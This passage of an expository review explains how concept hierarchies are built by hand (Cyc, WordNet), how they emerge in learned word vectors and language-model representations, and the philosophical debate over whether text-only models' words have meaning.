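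They had tested the translation by giving GPT-3 a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and it wrote a formula in which the date, not the person, touched the object. Their best evidence for the last proposal comes from a medical project in which statistics had linked mutations to diseases, but with a lot of noise. Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain the links, and one chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. Such chains also yielded predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could check against patient records. This is a good case for pairing statistics with explicit reasoning, although the statistics did not come from a language model.

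The argument against writing hierarchies by hand is that systems that learn from data now do most of the work the hierarchies were meant for. In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with simpler systems that lacked common sense, and he expected experience to decide. Chaudhri and colleagues, more than 30 researchers who want a new shared store of knowledge, say the question is still not conclusively settled. But they also say others have made great progress in several of Cyc's original uses, including search, translation, grammar correction and understanding speech. They credit neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs, which are large networks of simple facts about people, places and organisations. Commercial knowledge graphs mostly leave out common sense.

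The wet horse example depends on working out what "its" refers to, a standard test for language software. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) finds that language models have improved on earlier systems for some kinds of text and reference. Nobody had to write down for them that barns don't have heads. Porada also finds that the models often fail after slight changes to the context. Models from around 2020 judged the plausibility of events inconsistently when he moved between broader and narrower concepts, a task that a hierarchy should help with.

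Cyc was also supposed to outgrow hand-coding and begin to learn by reading once people had entered enough knowledge, according to Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). It never did so on the scale Lenat predicted. Liu complains that the company's secrecy made things worse and that there is still no evidence of general intelligence. The secrecy also makes Cyc hard to judge fairly, and Lenat and Marcus describe its methods at length without giving scores on a test that outsiders could repeat. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus concedes that Cyc will not simply replace language models, but he holds that the work of getting machines to reason about common sense "still must be done".

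Writing concepts by hand is no longer a convincing way to give a machine broad common sense. The case for using hand-written hierarchies to check and explain a model's answers is much stronger, because that doesn't require anyone to write down everything people know.

### Where people still write the rules

Chaudhri and colleagues recommend hand-written knowledge for jobs such as calculating income tax, where the rules already exist and somebody may have to justify the result. Current shared resources include Wikidata and BioPortal, a Stanford collection of biomedical ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field). Such resources have limits in medicine, where a simple link between a drug and a gene cannot express that the drug may raise the gene's activity in one context and lower it in another. Robot designers still build much of the everyday knowledge they need from scratch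 for each project.

Tudor and colleagues list uses of their own reasoning program, s(CASP), which is free to inspect and much simpler than Cyc. Engineers have used it to look for gaps in the requirements for aircraft systems and to model medical devices. Another version applies legal rules that leave room for discretion. In some chatbots, a language model translates the user's sentence into logical statements, s(CASP) reasons with them, and the model translates the result back into English. This is close to what Lenat and Marcus proposed, but on a small enough scale that people can write the rules. The answer still depends on the translation. If the model mistakenly writes that the date touches the blue object, the program will reach a wrong answer even though its reasoning is valid.

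### Whose meanings are they?

If someone replaces "penguin" with G17, "bird" with G4 and "flies" with G9 throughout the five rules, the program draws the same conclusions in the same order. Nothing in the program connects G17 with penguins, just as nothing in a rotated vector space connects a point with dogs. The people who wrote the rules and those who read the answers make that connection. This is the symbol grounding problem, which is easier to overlook when the symbols are readable. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that synsets "do not explain what the concepts are" and that WordNet's users must already have the concepts.

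A hand-built hierarchy has no better claim to understanding than a text-only language model if the test is reference or experience. If the test is conceptual role, it has a better claim than a table of cosine similarities between word vectors, because it records which way an inference runs and what the exceptions are. Whether it also has a better claim than a language model depends on which inferences one tests. Cyc's inferences are easier to inspect, but a chatbot can draw inferences about far more subjects.

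A hierarchy also has the advantage that it is clear what its symbols represent. Its authors decided that G17 stands for penguins, so attaching G17 to a puffin is plainly a mistake. By contrast, researchers who find a state inside a language model have to work out what it is supposed to track. But the hierarchy's clear standard comes from its authors' understanding of penguins, and the program can follow their rules without any understanding of its own.

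A hierarchy also doesn't show how people usually understand familiar words, because they seldom seem to reason through its levels. A language model that links "penguin" to "cannot fly" without using "bird" may be doing what people do. New words make a better test. Someone who hears that a muffelet is a dog can infer that it breathes, and a model that has learned the hierarchy should be able to do the same with a name that never appeared in its training text.

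## Hierarchies that appear in learned vectors

Cyc's staff spent four decades writing down facts such as "birds are animals." Nobody gives a language model such a list, but researchers who look for WordNet's hierarchy in its vectors find much of it. They have proved that simple networks and word counts can produce hierarchies, measured hierarchies in language models, and changed models' internal states to see whether their answers change. So far, this work explains how a hierarchy can get into the vectors better than it shows how a model uses it.

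### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that takes in the name of a thing and has to predict its properties. It has one layer between input and output, and it does nothing but multiply by tables of weights, which makes its learning simple enough to solve exactly. Nobody tells it which things belong together. Suppose it learns this table:

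| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, the procedure behind latent semantic analysis, breaks the table into patterns and gives each one a strength. What all four things share has strength 2.65, the difference between animals and plants has 1.73, and the differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose have 1 each. The network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about

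t = (1/s) × log(s/ε)

where ε is the small strength the pattern has at the start. If ε is 0.001, the network needs 4.3 units of time to finish separating animals from plants and 6.9 to finish separating the canary from the salmon. The broad distinction comes first because it accounts for more of the table. Without the middle layer, the factor 1/s disappears, and the two distinctions take 7.5 and 6.9 units, so the network learns them at nearly the same time.

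With the middle layer, the network also makes a temporary mistake about the salmon. About 2.6 units into training, its predicted value for "flies" is about 0.38, because it has learned most of the difference between animals and plants but little of the difference between the canary and the salmon. The value then falls towards 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with false beliefs that children form without being taught, such as the belief that worms have bones.

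The learned vectors also represent how typical a member is of its category. A sparrow's vector lies further along the line from fish to birds than a penguin's does, because a sparrow has more of the properties that birds usually share. A plain "is a" link cannot represent this difference in typicality.

Not every grouping is learnable. For separate categories hidden in noisy data, Saxe and colleagues found that learning depends on a single quantity:

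C = SNR × (items in category × properties in category) / √(all items × all properties)

SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. The network learns the category only if C is above 1. Suppose there are 1,000 things and 1,600 properties in all, and SNR is 1. If the category has 40 things that tend to share 40 properties, C is 1.26 and the network can learn it. If it has 30 things that tend to share 30 properties, C is 0.71 and the network can't learn it.

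The network in this theory gets a tidy list of properties, however, and a language model gets sentences.

### Building the tree into the space

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, started from a known hierarchy and looked for a space that suits it. Trees fit badly into flat space. If every concept has two children, the number of concepts doubles at each level, while the edge of a flat disc grows only in proportion to its radius. Nickel and Kiela used hyperbolic space, where the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. One can draw it as a disc of radius 1 with an unusual rule for distance:

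d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

The step from the centre to a point 0.1 away covers a distance of 0.20, while the step from 0.8 to 0.9 covers 0.75, although both look equally long on the drawing. General concepts can therefore be placed near the centre, with thousands of specific ones near the edge.

The program learned from WordNet's links. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) counts 743,241 links among 82,114 nouns, including indirect ones such as the link from "canary" to "animal". It finds that hyperbolic vectors reproduce these links much better than flat ones do. *Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this advantage shrinks as the vectors get longer. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) reproduced WordNet more accurately than either flat or hyperbolic vectors by giving each concept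 a whole subspace, such as a line or a plane, instead of a point.

All of this shows that vectors can store a hierarchy that somebody supplies. Whether ordinary text supplies one is a separate question.

### A parent plus a perpendicular step

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) looks for a hierarchy in two existing models, Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3. It examines the last step of the calculation, where the model takes the dot product of a vector for the context with a stored vector for each token. A higher dot product makes the token more probable.

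Their argument starts from what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the context vector should make animal words more probable without favouring birds over fish. It must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, and they choose the zero point so that its dot product with every other word is 0. A vector for "bird" must do the same for birds. This arrangement meets both demands with two numbers per vector:

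| | word vector | dot product with "animal", (1, 0) | dot product with "bird", (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| trout | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". Park and colleagues prove that, if vectors of this kind exist, every child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a step perpendicular to it.

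They tested this on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. For each concept, they calculated a vector from 70% of the words that fall under it, then checked the other 30%. In Gemma 2B, the held-out nouns had dot products with the concept's vector close to the predicted value, while random words had dot products close to 0. When the researchers shuffled which word had which vector, the dot products for the held-out words also fell to about 0. The model's final table of word vectors therefore contains information about which words name animals, birds and so on.

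The right angles are harder to interpret. Before measuring them, Park and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Like the rescaling that Steck and colleagues studied, this changes the angles but not the model's predictions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also argues that these right angles occur almost everywhere, even where they should not.

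A small example shows how overlapping word lists can produce a right angle between a concept's vector and the step to a narrower concept. Suppose four words have vectors with nothing in common: "robin" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "wren" is (0, 1, 0, 0), "trout" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "eel" is (0, 0, 0, 1). If each concept is the average of its words, "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from "animal" to "bird" is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with "animal" is 0, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees. The word vectors contain no hierarchy. The angle is 90 degrees because every bird word is also on the list of animal words. Park and colleagues calculate their concept vectors in a more elaborate way, but their lists overlap in the same way.

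### Word counts that fall with distance

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a hierarchy from counts of neighbouring words. They put these counts into a matrix with one row and one column for each word:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

M resembles PMI and uses the same probabilities. For "cat" and "purr" in the earlier example, PMI is 2.30 and M is 1.64. But M stays between −2 and 2, so a pair that never occurs together gets −2 instead of minus infinity.

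Their main assumption is that M depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet's tree, and that it is positive and falls as the number of steps grows. "Tree" should occur near "plant" more often than near "organism", after allowing for how common the words are. On English Wikipedia, the average of M falls roughly along the curve

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps. Individual pairs scatter around the average, and the proofs ignore this scatter.

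The next step uses the matrix's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values, one for each word, that multiplying by the matrix only stretches. The stretching factor is the pattern's eigenvalue. Word2vec-style vectors with 100 numbers use only the 100 patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and patterns with larger eigenvalues make the word vectors differ more.

Nava and Wyart prove that, for trees in which every concept above the bottom level has exactly two children, one can always choose the eigenvectors so that each is either a level pattern or a split pattern. A level pattern gives all words at the same level the same value. A split pattern belongs to one branching point, gives opposite values to the two sides below that point, and is 0 everywhere else.

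The other theorem is about how the patterns rank by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a level pattern whose values all have the same sign. Among the split patterns, the strongest at a higher branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as the strongest at a lower one. Broad divisions therefore come before fine ones, as in Saxe and colleagues' network, but here no one has to supply a list of properties.

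### Seven organisms

Consider a tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" below "animal", and "flower" and "tree" below "plant". The fitted curve gives these values:

| steps apart | example | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 |
| 4 | bird and flower | 0.014 |

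The pattern for the split between birds and fish assigns 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to the other five words. Multiplying the matrix by this pattern gives "bird" a new value of f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 and "fish" a value of −1.80. Each of the other words is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the contributions from those two cancel and its value stays at 0. The multiplication therefore scales the whole pattern by 1.80, which is its eigenvalue.

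For the split between animals and plants, let "animal" be 1, "bird" and "fish" 0.87, "plant" −1, "flower" and "tree" −0.87, and "organism" 0. The new value for "animal" is

f(0) + 2 × 0.87 × f(1) − f(2) − 2 × 0.87 × f(3) = 1.967 + 0.995 − 0.166 − 0.084 = 2.71

The same sum for "bird" gives 2.36, which is 2.71 times 0.87, so the whole pattern stretches by a factor of 2.71. This split is stronger because "animal", "bird" and "fish" are close to one another and reinforce each other's values.

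The seven eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The largest belongs to the pattern in which all seven words have the same sign. The value 1.80 appears twice because the split between flowers and trees is as strong as the one between birds and fish. If each word had only two numbers, "bird" and "fish" would have identical vectors, while "bird" and "flower" would have different ones.

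The order does not depend on these numbers. The strength of the strongest animal-plant pattern is the largest eigenvalue of a two-by-two matrix with rows (1.80, 0.74) and (0.74, 2.11). For birds and fish, the matrix is just the top-left entry, 1.80. Adding a row and a column to a symmetric matrix cannot lower its largest eigenvalue, so the animal-plant pattern must be at least as strong as the bird-fish one. The same argument applies to taller trees, because the matrix for each smaller split is the corner of the matrix for a larger one.

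M is symmetric, so no single entry can show the direction of a relation, such as that birds are animals but not the reverse. But the pattern with eigenvalue 1.73 ranks the words from general to specific, with 1 for "organism", 0.07 for "animal" and "plant", and −0.48 for the four words at the bottom. This ranking and the splits are together enough to work out that "bird" belongs under "animal" in this tree. A cosine loses this information because it adds all the patterns together.

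### Tests against shuffled labels

Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each top word, and compared the predicted patterns with those in real vectors. Patterns with equal eigenvalues can mix in real data, so they compared the strongest k patterns as a group. The score is 1 if the predicted and real groups cover the same directions, and about k/15 by chance.

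They calculated vectors directly from the Wikipedia matrix instead of training word2vec, so the comparison mainly checks that noise in the counts doesn't hide the tree. The more independent test uses Gemma 2B's final table of word vectors, which came from training a language model. Both kinds of vector matched the predictions far better than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels, giving each word some other word's vector. The match was also better than in a stricter control, where they shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. With trees of seven words, they could test 144 top words instead of 21, and most of these passed as well.

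They then examined Park and colleagues' right angles using artificial vectors made only from WordNet distances and the fitted curve. When they used Park and colleagues' method to calculate concept vectors from these, the steps from parent to child were nearly perpendicular to the parent, as in Gemma, though the angles varied more. Vectors that were never used to predict words can therefore pass a test that Park and colleagues derived from how a model predicts words. The angles moved away from 90 degrees when the researchers assigned parents at random or shuffled the vectors among the words. The second result suggests that overlapping word lists do not fully explain the right angles.

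The theory and its tests have limits. Nava and Wyart removed ambiguous words, leaving 11,735 words with one meaning each. Their proofs extend to trees with more than two children per concept, but only if every concept at a given level has the same number, and WordNet is far less regular. They have no theory of how training a transformer produces these patterns, so they measured the match with Gemma but did not derive it from the theorems. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, though still better than with shuffled labels.

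### A dolphin among the fish

The middle layers are where Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies. When a model processes a prompt about Osaka, it has an internal vector for "Osaka" at one layer and goes on to compute one for "Japan" at a later layer. The researchers approximated the calculation in between with a linear map:

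parent = W × child + b

They estimated a separate matrix W and offset b for each level of each hierarchy, using eight examples at a time. W and b define a map between child and parent vectors. Running this map backwards gives each parent a direction in the space of child vectors, and the method assigns each child to the parent whose direction has the highest dot product with the child's vector. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

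To see whether the model uses these directions, they changed its internal vectors. For "Paris is part of", they would subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and count a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| | accuracy of the linear map | success of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| people | 0.89 | 0.65 |
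| organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| places | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 |

In all five domains, the maps did better on both measures than a standard classifier or a simple average of the child vectors. One intervention changed the city of Silvassa's country from India to Japan, but another failed to change LeBron James's sport from basketball to tennis.

Sakata and colleagues kept only the items that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, which removed more than half of the items for the most specific research topics. These accuracy figures are therefore the share of known items that a linear map can recover, and don't measure how many categories the model knows.

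Sakata and colleagues' method uses a separate linear map for each level of the hierarchy, and nothing ensures that their results are consistent. One map correctly put the dolphin among the cetaceans, but the map for the next level put it among fish instead of mammals. The researchers had already removed the items that the model itself got wrong, so this mistake came from the map. The maps also put Leping, a Chinese city, in both India and Eastern Asia, which does not include India. A program that climbs WordNet cannot produce such contradictions, because it reaches each level from the one below.

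The five hierarchies also mix different relations. Osaka is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan, and Lionel Messi is a member of the class of footballers. The organism hierarchy comes closest to the "is a" relation between concepts, and the interventions worked a little more than half the time there.

Maps trained on one domain often recovered parents in another, but interventions using those maps mostly failed there, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. Even so, the directions for different domains form similar shapes. On a measure of difference in shape, two hierarchical domains differed by 1.88 on average, compared with 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text.

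Being able to read a category from a model's vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it in that form. For Qwen3 14B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the linear map found the right parent for organisms 80% of the time, but interventions succeeded only 12% of the time. Both figures cover only items that all four models in the study had answered correctly. Sakata and colleagues suggest that whatever drives this model's answers may not be linear.

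### Where the hierarchy comes from and what it does

Park and colleagues explain the geometry by its function. Perpendicular refinements would let a model switch from birds to fish without also changing whether its output is about animals. Nava and Wyart trace the geometry to the text, where words that are close in the hierarchy tend to occur together. Compressing the counts of these co-occurrences puts the broad divisions first.

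Nava and Wyart have the stronger case about where the hierarchy comes from. Their account explains both the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found and why vectors made from simple counts have the same structure. It does not require the hierarchy to be useful. Vectors can contain a hierarchy without anyone writing one by hand, but people's knowledge still enters through the text, since writers mention birds and animals together partly because they know that birds are animals.

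Explaining where a structure came from doesn't show whether the model uses it, and Nava and Wyart accept that this one may be useful. Sakata and colleagues' interventions are evidence that Llama uses something similar when it names a category. But the researchers changed the category and then checked only its name. In Quillian's network, the link from "canary" to "bird" lets the program conclude that a canary has skin. The matching experiment would push "dolphin" towards "fish" inside a model and then ask whether dolphins have gills. If the answers about gills, lungs and milk all changed together, that would be evidence of inheritance. Finding a tree in the vectors, or changing one label, doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for reasoning with categories.

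Counts of neighbouring words also cannot explain how a model handles a new word. "Muffelet" has no counts, so it has no place in the tree. Yet a current chatbot that reads "a muffelet is a dog" can easily infer that a muffelet breathes. It must get the link between "muffelet" and "dog" from the sentence, probably through attention, and Nava and Wyart's theory does not cover that step.

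## Arguments over whether text alone can give words meaning

A chatbot that reads "a muffelet is a dog" can infer that a muffelet breathes, but the sentence connects "muffelet" only to another word. Sceptics argue that no number of such connections can give a word meaning. Defenders reply either that the connections are a large part of meaning, or that words keep the meanings they had for the people who wrote the text. Most of the arguments start from an imaginary case, and their conclusions depend a good deal on what the case leaves out.

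### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the symbols, copies out the symbols that the rules specify, and passes back answers that seem fluent. Searle argued:

1. A computer program only manipulates symbols, following rules about their form.
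2. The man does the same, and he understands no Chinese.
3. So manipulating symbols by such rules is not enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the questions were about. A defender can say this only shows that the English speaker in him has no access to any understanding the system has.

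Luca and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand, but they think this is because its rule book is too primitive to contain any model of how the meanings of Chinese words are related. A rule book that did what GPT-3 does would have to include its 175 billion weights, and at one multiplication per second the man in the room would need more than 5,000 years to produce a single token. Intuitions about a man with a book may therefore be a poor guide to whether such a system understands.

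The argument also depends on the general claim that symbol manipulation can never produce meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. A network trained on the form of text might learn more than form, and the example of the man in the room doesn't rule that out.

### A dictionary, an octopus and an Indian oboe

Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese will go round in circles. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this predicament in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. As an argument against text-only models, it runs:

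1. Definitions connect words only to other words.
2. Words have meaning for a system only if some of them connect to things through perception and action.
3. A model trained only on text has no such connections.
4. So its words have no meaning for it.

In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad says that ChatGPT does not understand, and that no one understands how it can do what it does. People connect some words to things through their senses (direct grounding) and learn others from descriptions (indirect grounding), so anyone who has met a dog can learn the word "muffelet" from one sentence. One of Harnad's hunches is that ChatGPT, which has only the descriptions, benefits from the direct grounding of the people who wrote them.

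Harnad's test for grounding is whether a robot can do everything a person can do with objects as well as with words. He points out that Searle's argument would fail against such a robot. Searle could carry out every step of a chatbot's program himself, but he couldn't become the robot, because seeing and moving are not just steps in a program.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. In their story, which *Agentic Large Language Models* retells, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but it can't help when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear. Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside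 language, and that a learner given only text can't work out that relation because it receives only the form.

The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Chatbots can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them. A sceptic can fairly reply that an octopus with access to the whole web still hasn't met a bear, but that objection concerns reference and gives no reason to expect bad advice. Newer systems also weaken the premise that a model receives only form. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a program that deletes a file and then cannot open it, which is feedback from the world on the word "delete". But this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and it changes the model's weights only if engineers use it for further training.

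The computer scientist Christopher Manning thinks relations between words are enough to give a word some meaning. His example is the shehnai, an instrument that most English speakers have never seen or heard. If someone tells them it is like a traditional Indian oboe, the word has some meaning for them. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, replies that this works because they already understand "Indian" and "oboe". He distinguishes co-text, the surrounding words, from context, which includes the situation and the world people live in. Someone who knew only how "shehnai" relates to other words, and understood none of those words, would not know what it meant.

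Durt is right about the example, since it starts with a listener who already has a language. But his reply assumes that the relations among words contribute nothing to meaning unless someone has already grounded some of those words, which defenders of conceptual role deny.

### Meaning as a place in a web of concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that reference is less important than sceptics suppose. "Justice" has no object that anyone can point to, and "perpetual motion machine" has none at all, yet both expressions are perfectly meaningful. Their argument has three steps:

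1. A concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts.
2. Text is rich evidence about these roles, because people use the concepts when they write.
3. Language models behave as if they have learned many of the roles, so they probably have some meaning.

One difficulty is holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on all its links to other words. If that is right, a child who learns that chocolate poisons dogs changes the meanings of "dog", "chocolate" and everything connected to them, and no two people mean the same thing by a word. A defender can say that only some links count, but then has to say which. It may be better to accept that meanings can be similar to different degrees, so that the child means nearly the same thing by "dog" after the lesson as before.

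The other difficulty is getting from roles to truth conditions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, illustrate it with an AND gate, a simple electronic circuit with two inputs:

| input A | input B | output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They point out that 1 and 0 could stand for true and false, but also for bright and dim or any other pair of states. Even if they are known to stand for true and false, what the circuit computes depends on which is which. If 1 stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the circuit computes "and". If 1 stands for "false", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same circuit computes "or". Adding circuits for "or" and "not" doesn't settle which reading is right, because the swap turns the "or" circuit into "and" and leaves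 "not" unchanged, so the relations among the circuits fit both readings equally well.

A language model provides more evidence for one interpretation than a circuit does, because it also produces sentences. If the meanings of "true" and "false" were swapped, most of what a chatbot now states would be false, which is a good reason to prefer the ordinary reading. But this reason relies on facts about the world, so it brings back the connection to the world that the theory was meant to do without. The philosopher Ned Block included such connections in his well-known version of conceptual role theory from the start. Millière and Buckner note that Block's roles link sensory input to behaviour. By his standard, a text-only model has at most part of a conceptual role.

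### Luke, Peano and the ants

Suppose that some ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, a student who has just read them in a short article and had never heard of Peano before. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this case to argue that a text-only model's words may refer to things. The ants have said nothing. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result. Their argument is:

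1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him and his only real belief about him is false.
2. What gives the word its reference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. Language models are plausibly part of that community too.
4. So a model's word "Peano" plausibly refers to Peano.

The second step comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Kripke's view that a word such as "zebra" passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that started with zebras. Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like ours but has a different chemical, XYZ, in its lakes and taps. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

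The third step is the weakest, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved it. Luke borrows a single name, and many of his other words already connect to his own experience, whereas a text-only model would have to borrow its entire vocabulary. Søgaard writes that Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the causal account for some kinds of word but not as a general explanation of reference.

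Søgaard objects that causal contact is too easy to achieve. A model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would have the same causal link to its training text as ChatGPT has. Mandelkern and Linzen can answer that such a model doesn't take part in conversation, so nobody would count it as a member of the community. But then membership depends on what a system can do with words, not only on the words' history.

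Even if Mandelkern and Linzen's argument succeeds, it settles only whether a model's words refer, and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

### Does a speaker have to mean it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can refer to things they know nothing about. They argue that a speaker still needs the right intentions:

1. Words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about them.
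2. Language models cannot have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

Their best case for the first premise involves a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant. Kripke also held that borrowing a name requires intending to use it for the same thing. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

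A speaker's intentions need not be conscious or sophisticated. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and that she implicitly intends the animal because her concept of the animal caused her to speak. They argue that a language model has nothing similar, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means.

That is true of the static vector, but not of the contextual vectors that later layers compute. If a model's state for "bat" resembles its states for other flying animals, and this state leads it to write about wings, then the model has something close to an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. They could answer that the state isn't a concept of bats unless it is about bats. But that is the grounding problem again, and appealing to intentions adds nothing to it.

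Several philosophers, whose views Millière and Buckner summarise, reject the first premise instead. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke requires, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp rejects the requirement altogether. She cites cases in which people refer involuntarily, and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a reference on. Emma Borg holds that a model's sentences get their standard meanings by deference to the community, although the model lacks the kind of intentionality that agency or conscious understanding would require.

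These replies explain the standard meanings of words better than they explain what a word refers to on a particular occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask what "Muhammad" refers to when a chatbot tells a customer of that name his credit score. *Making AI Intelligible* proposes that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information that came with it in training. If that source is the boxer Muhammad Ali, the chatbot has said something about Ali's credit score. The obvious reply is that the customer's own message also supplies the name, and this more recent source should determine what the name refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for words whose interpretation a model takes from the user's prompt. Since chatbots usually write in reply to someone, the exception may cover much of what they write.

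### Photocopies and new names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that a language model's outputs derive their meaning from its training text, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means even though the photocopier has no intentions. The model recombines the words of its training text in ways that are sensitive to whether the result is intelligible.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the meaning of one text, whereas a model writes new ones. They also propose a thought experiment about English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If a model's training text had the same statistics in both languages, the model would learn the same weights and write the same sentences in either case. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning.

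But texts with the same statistics and different meanings are harder to find than this argument implies. If "kettle" meant umbrella, people would write about taking a kettle out in the rain, and the statistics would change unless the other words, or the world, changed to match. Even if such texts existed, they wouldn't show that the words in them are meaningless. People on Earth and Twin Earth can have the same beliefs about "water" and write the same sentences about it, and nobody concludes that the word is meaningless on either planet.

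Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own view. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up a name for one of its parts. Nobody has used the name before, so the model cannot have inherited its reference. They suggest that if beliefs and intentions best explain a model's behaviour, then the model has them, including the intention to name something. Pepp suggests a simpler ability to have a particular object in mind, which comes before language. Both suggestions give up the main attraction of the photocopier comparison, which was that it required no mental states. One could instead say that the name refers to nothing until the user starts using it, though this would be odd to say about names that people make up.

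Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal and learns something true. On their view, people can rely on a chatbot's answers for much the same purposes even if the outputs have no meaning, so the chatbot's usefulness is not evidence against the view.

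### Søgaard's positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by asking whether models have inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) and whether they have referential semantics (relations between text and the world).

| Position | Inference | Reference | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All syntax | no | no | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inference only | yes | no | Piantadosi and Hill |
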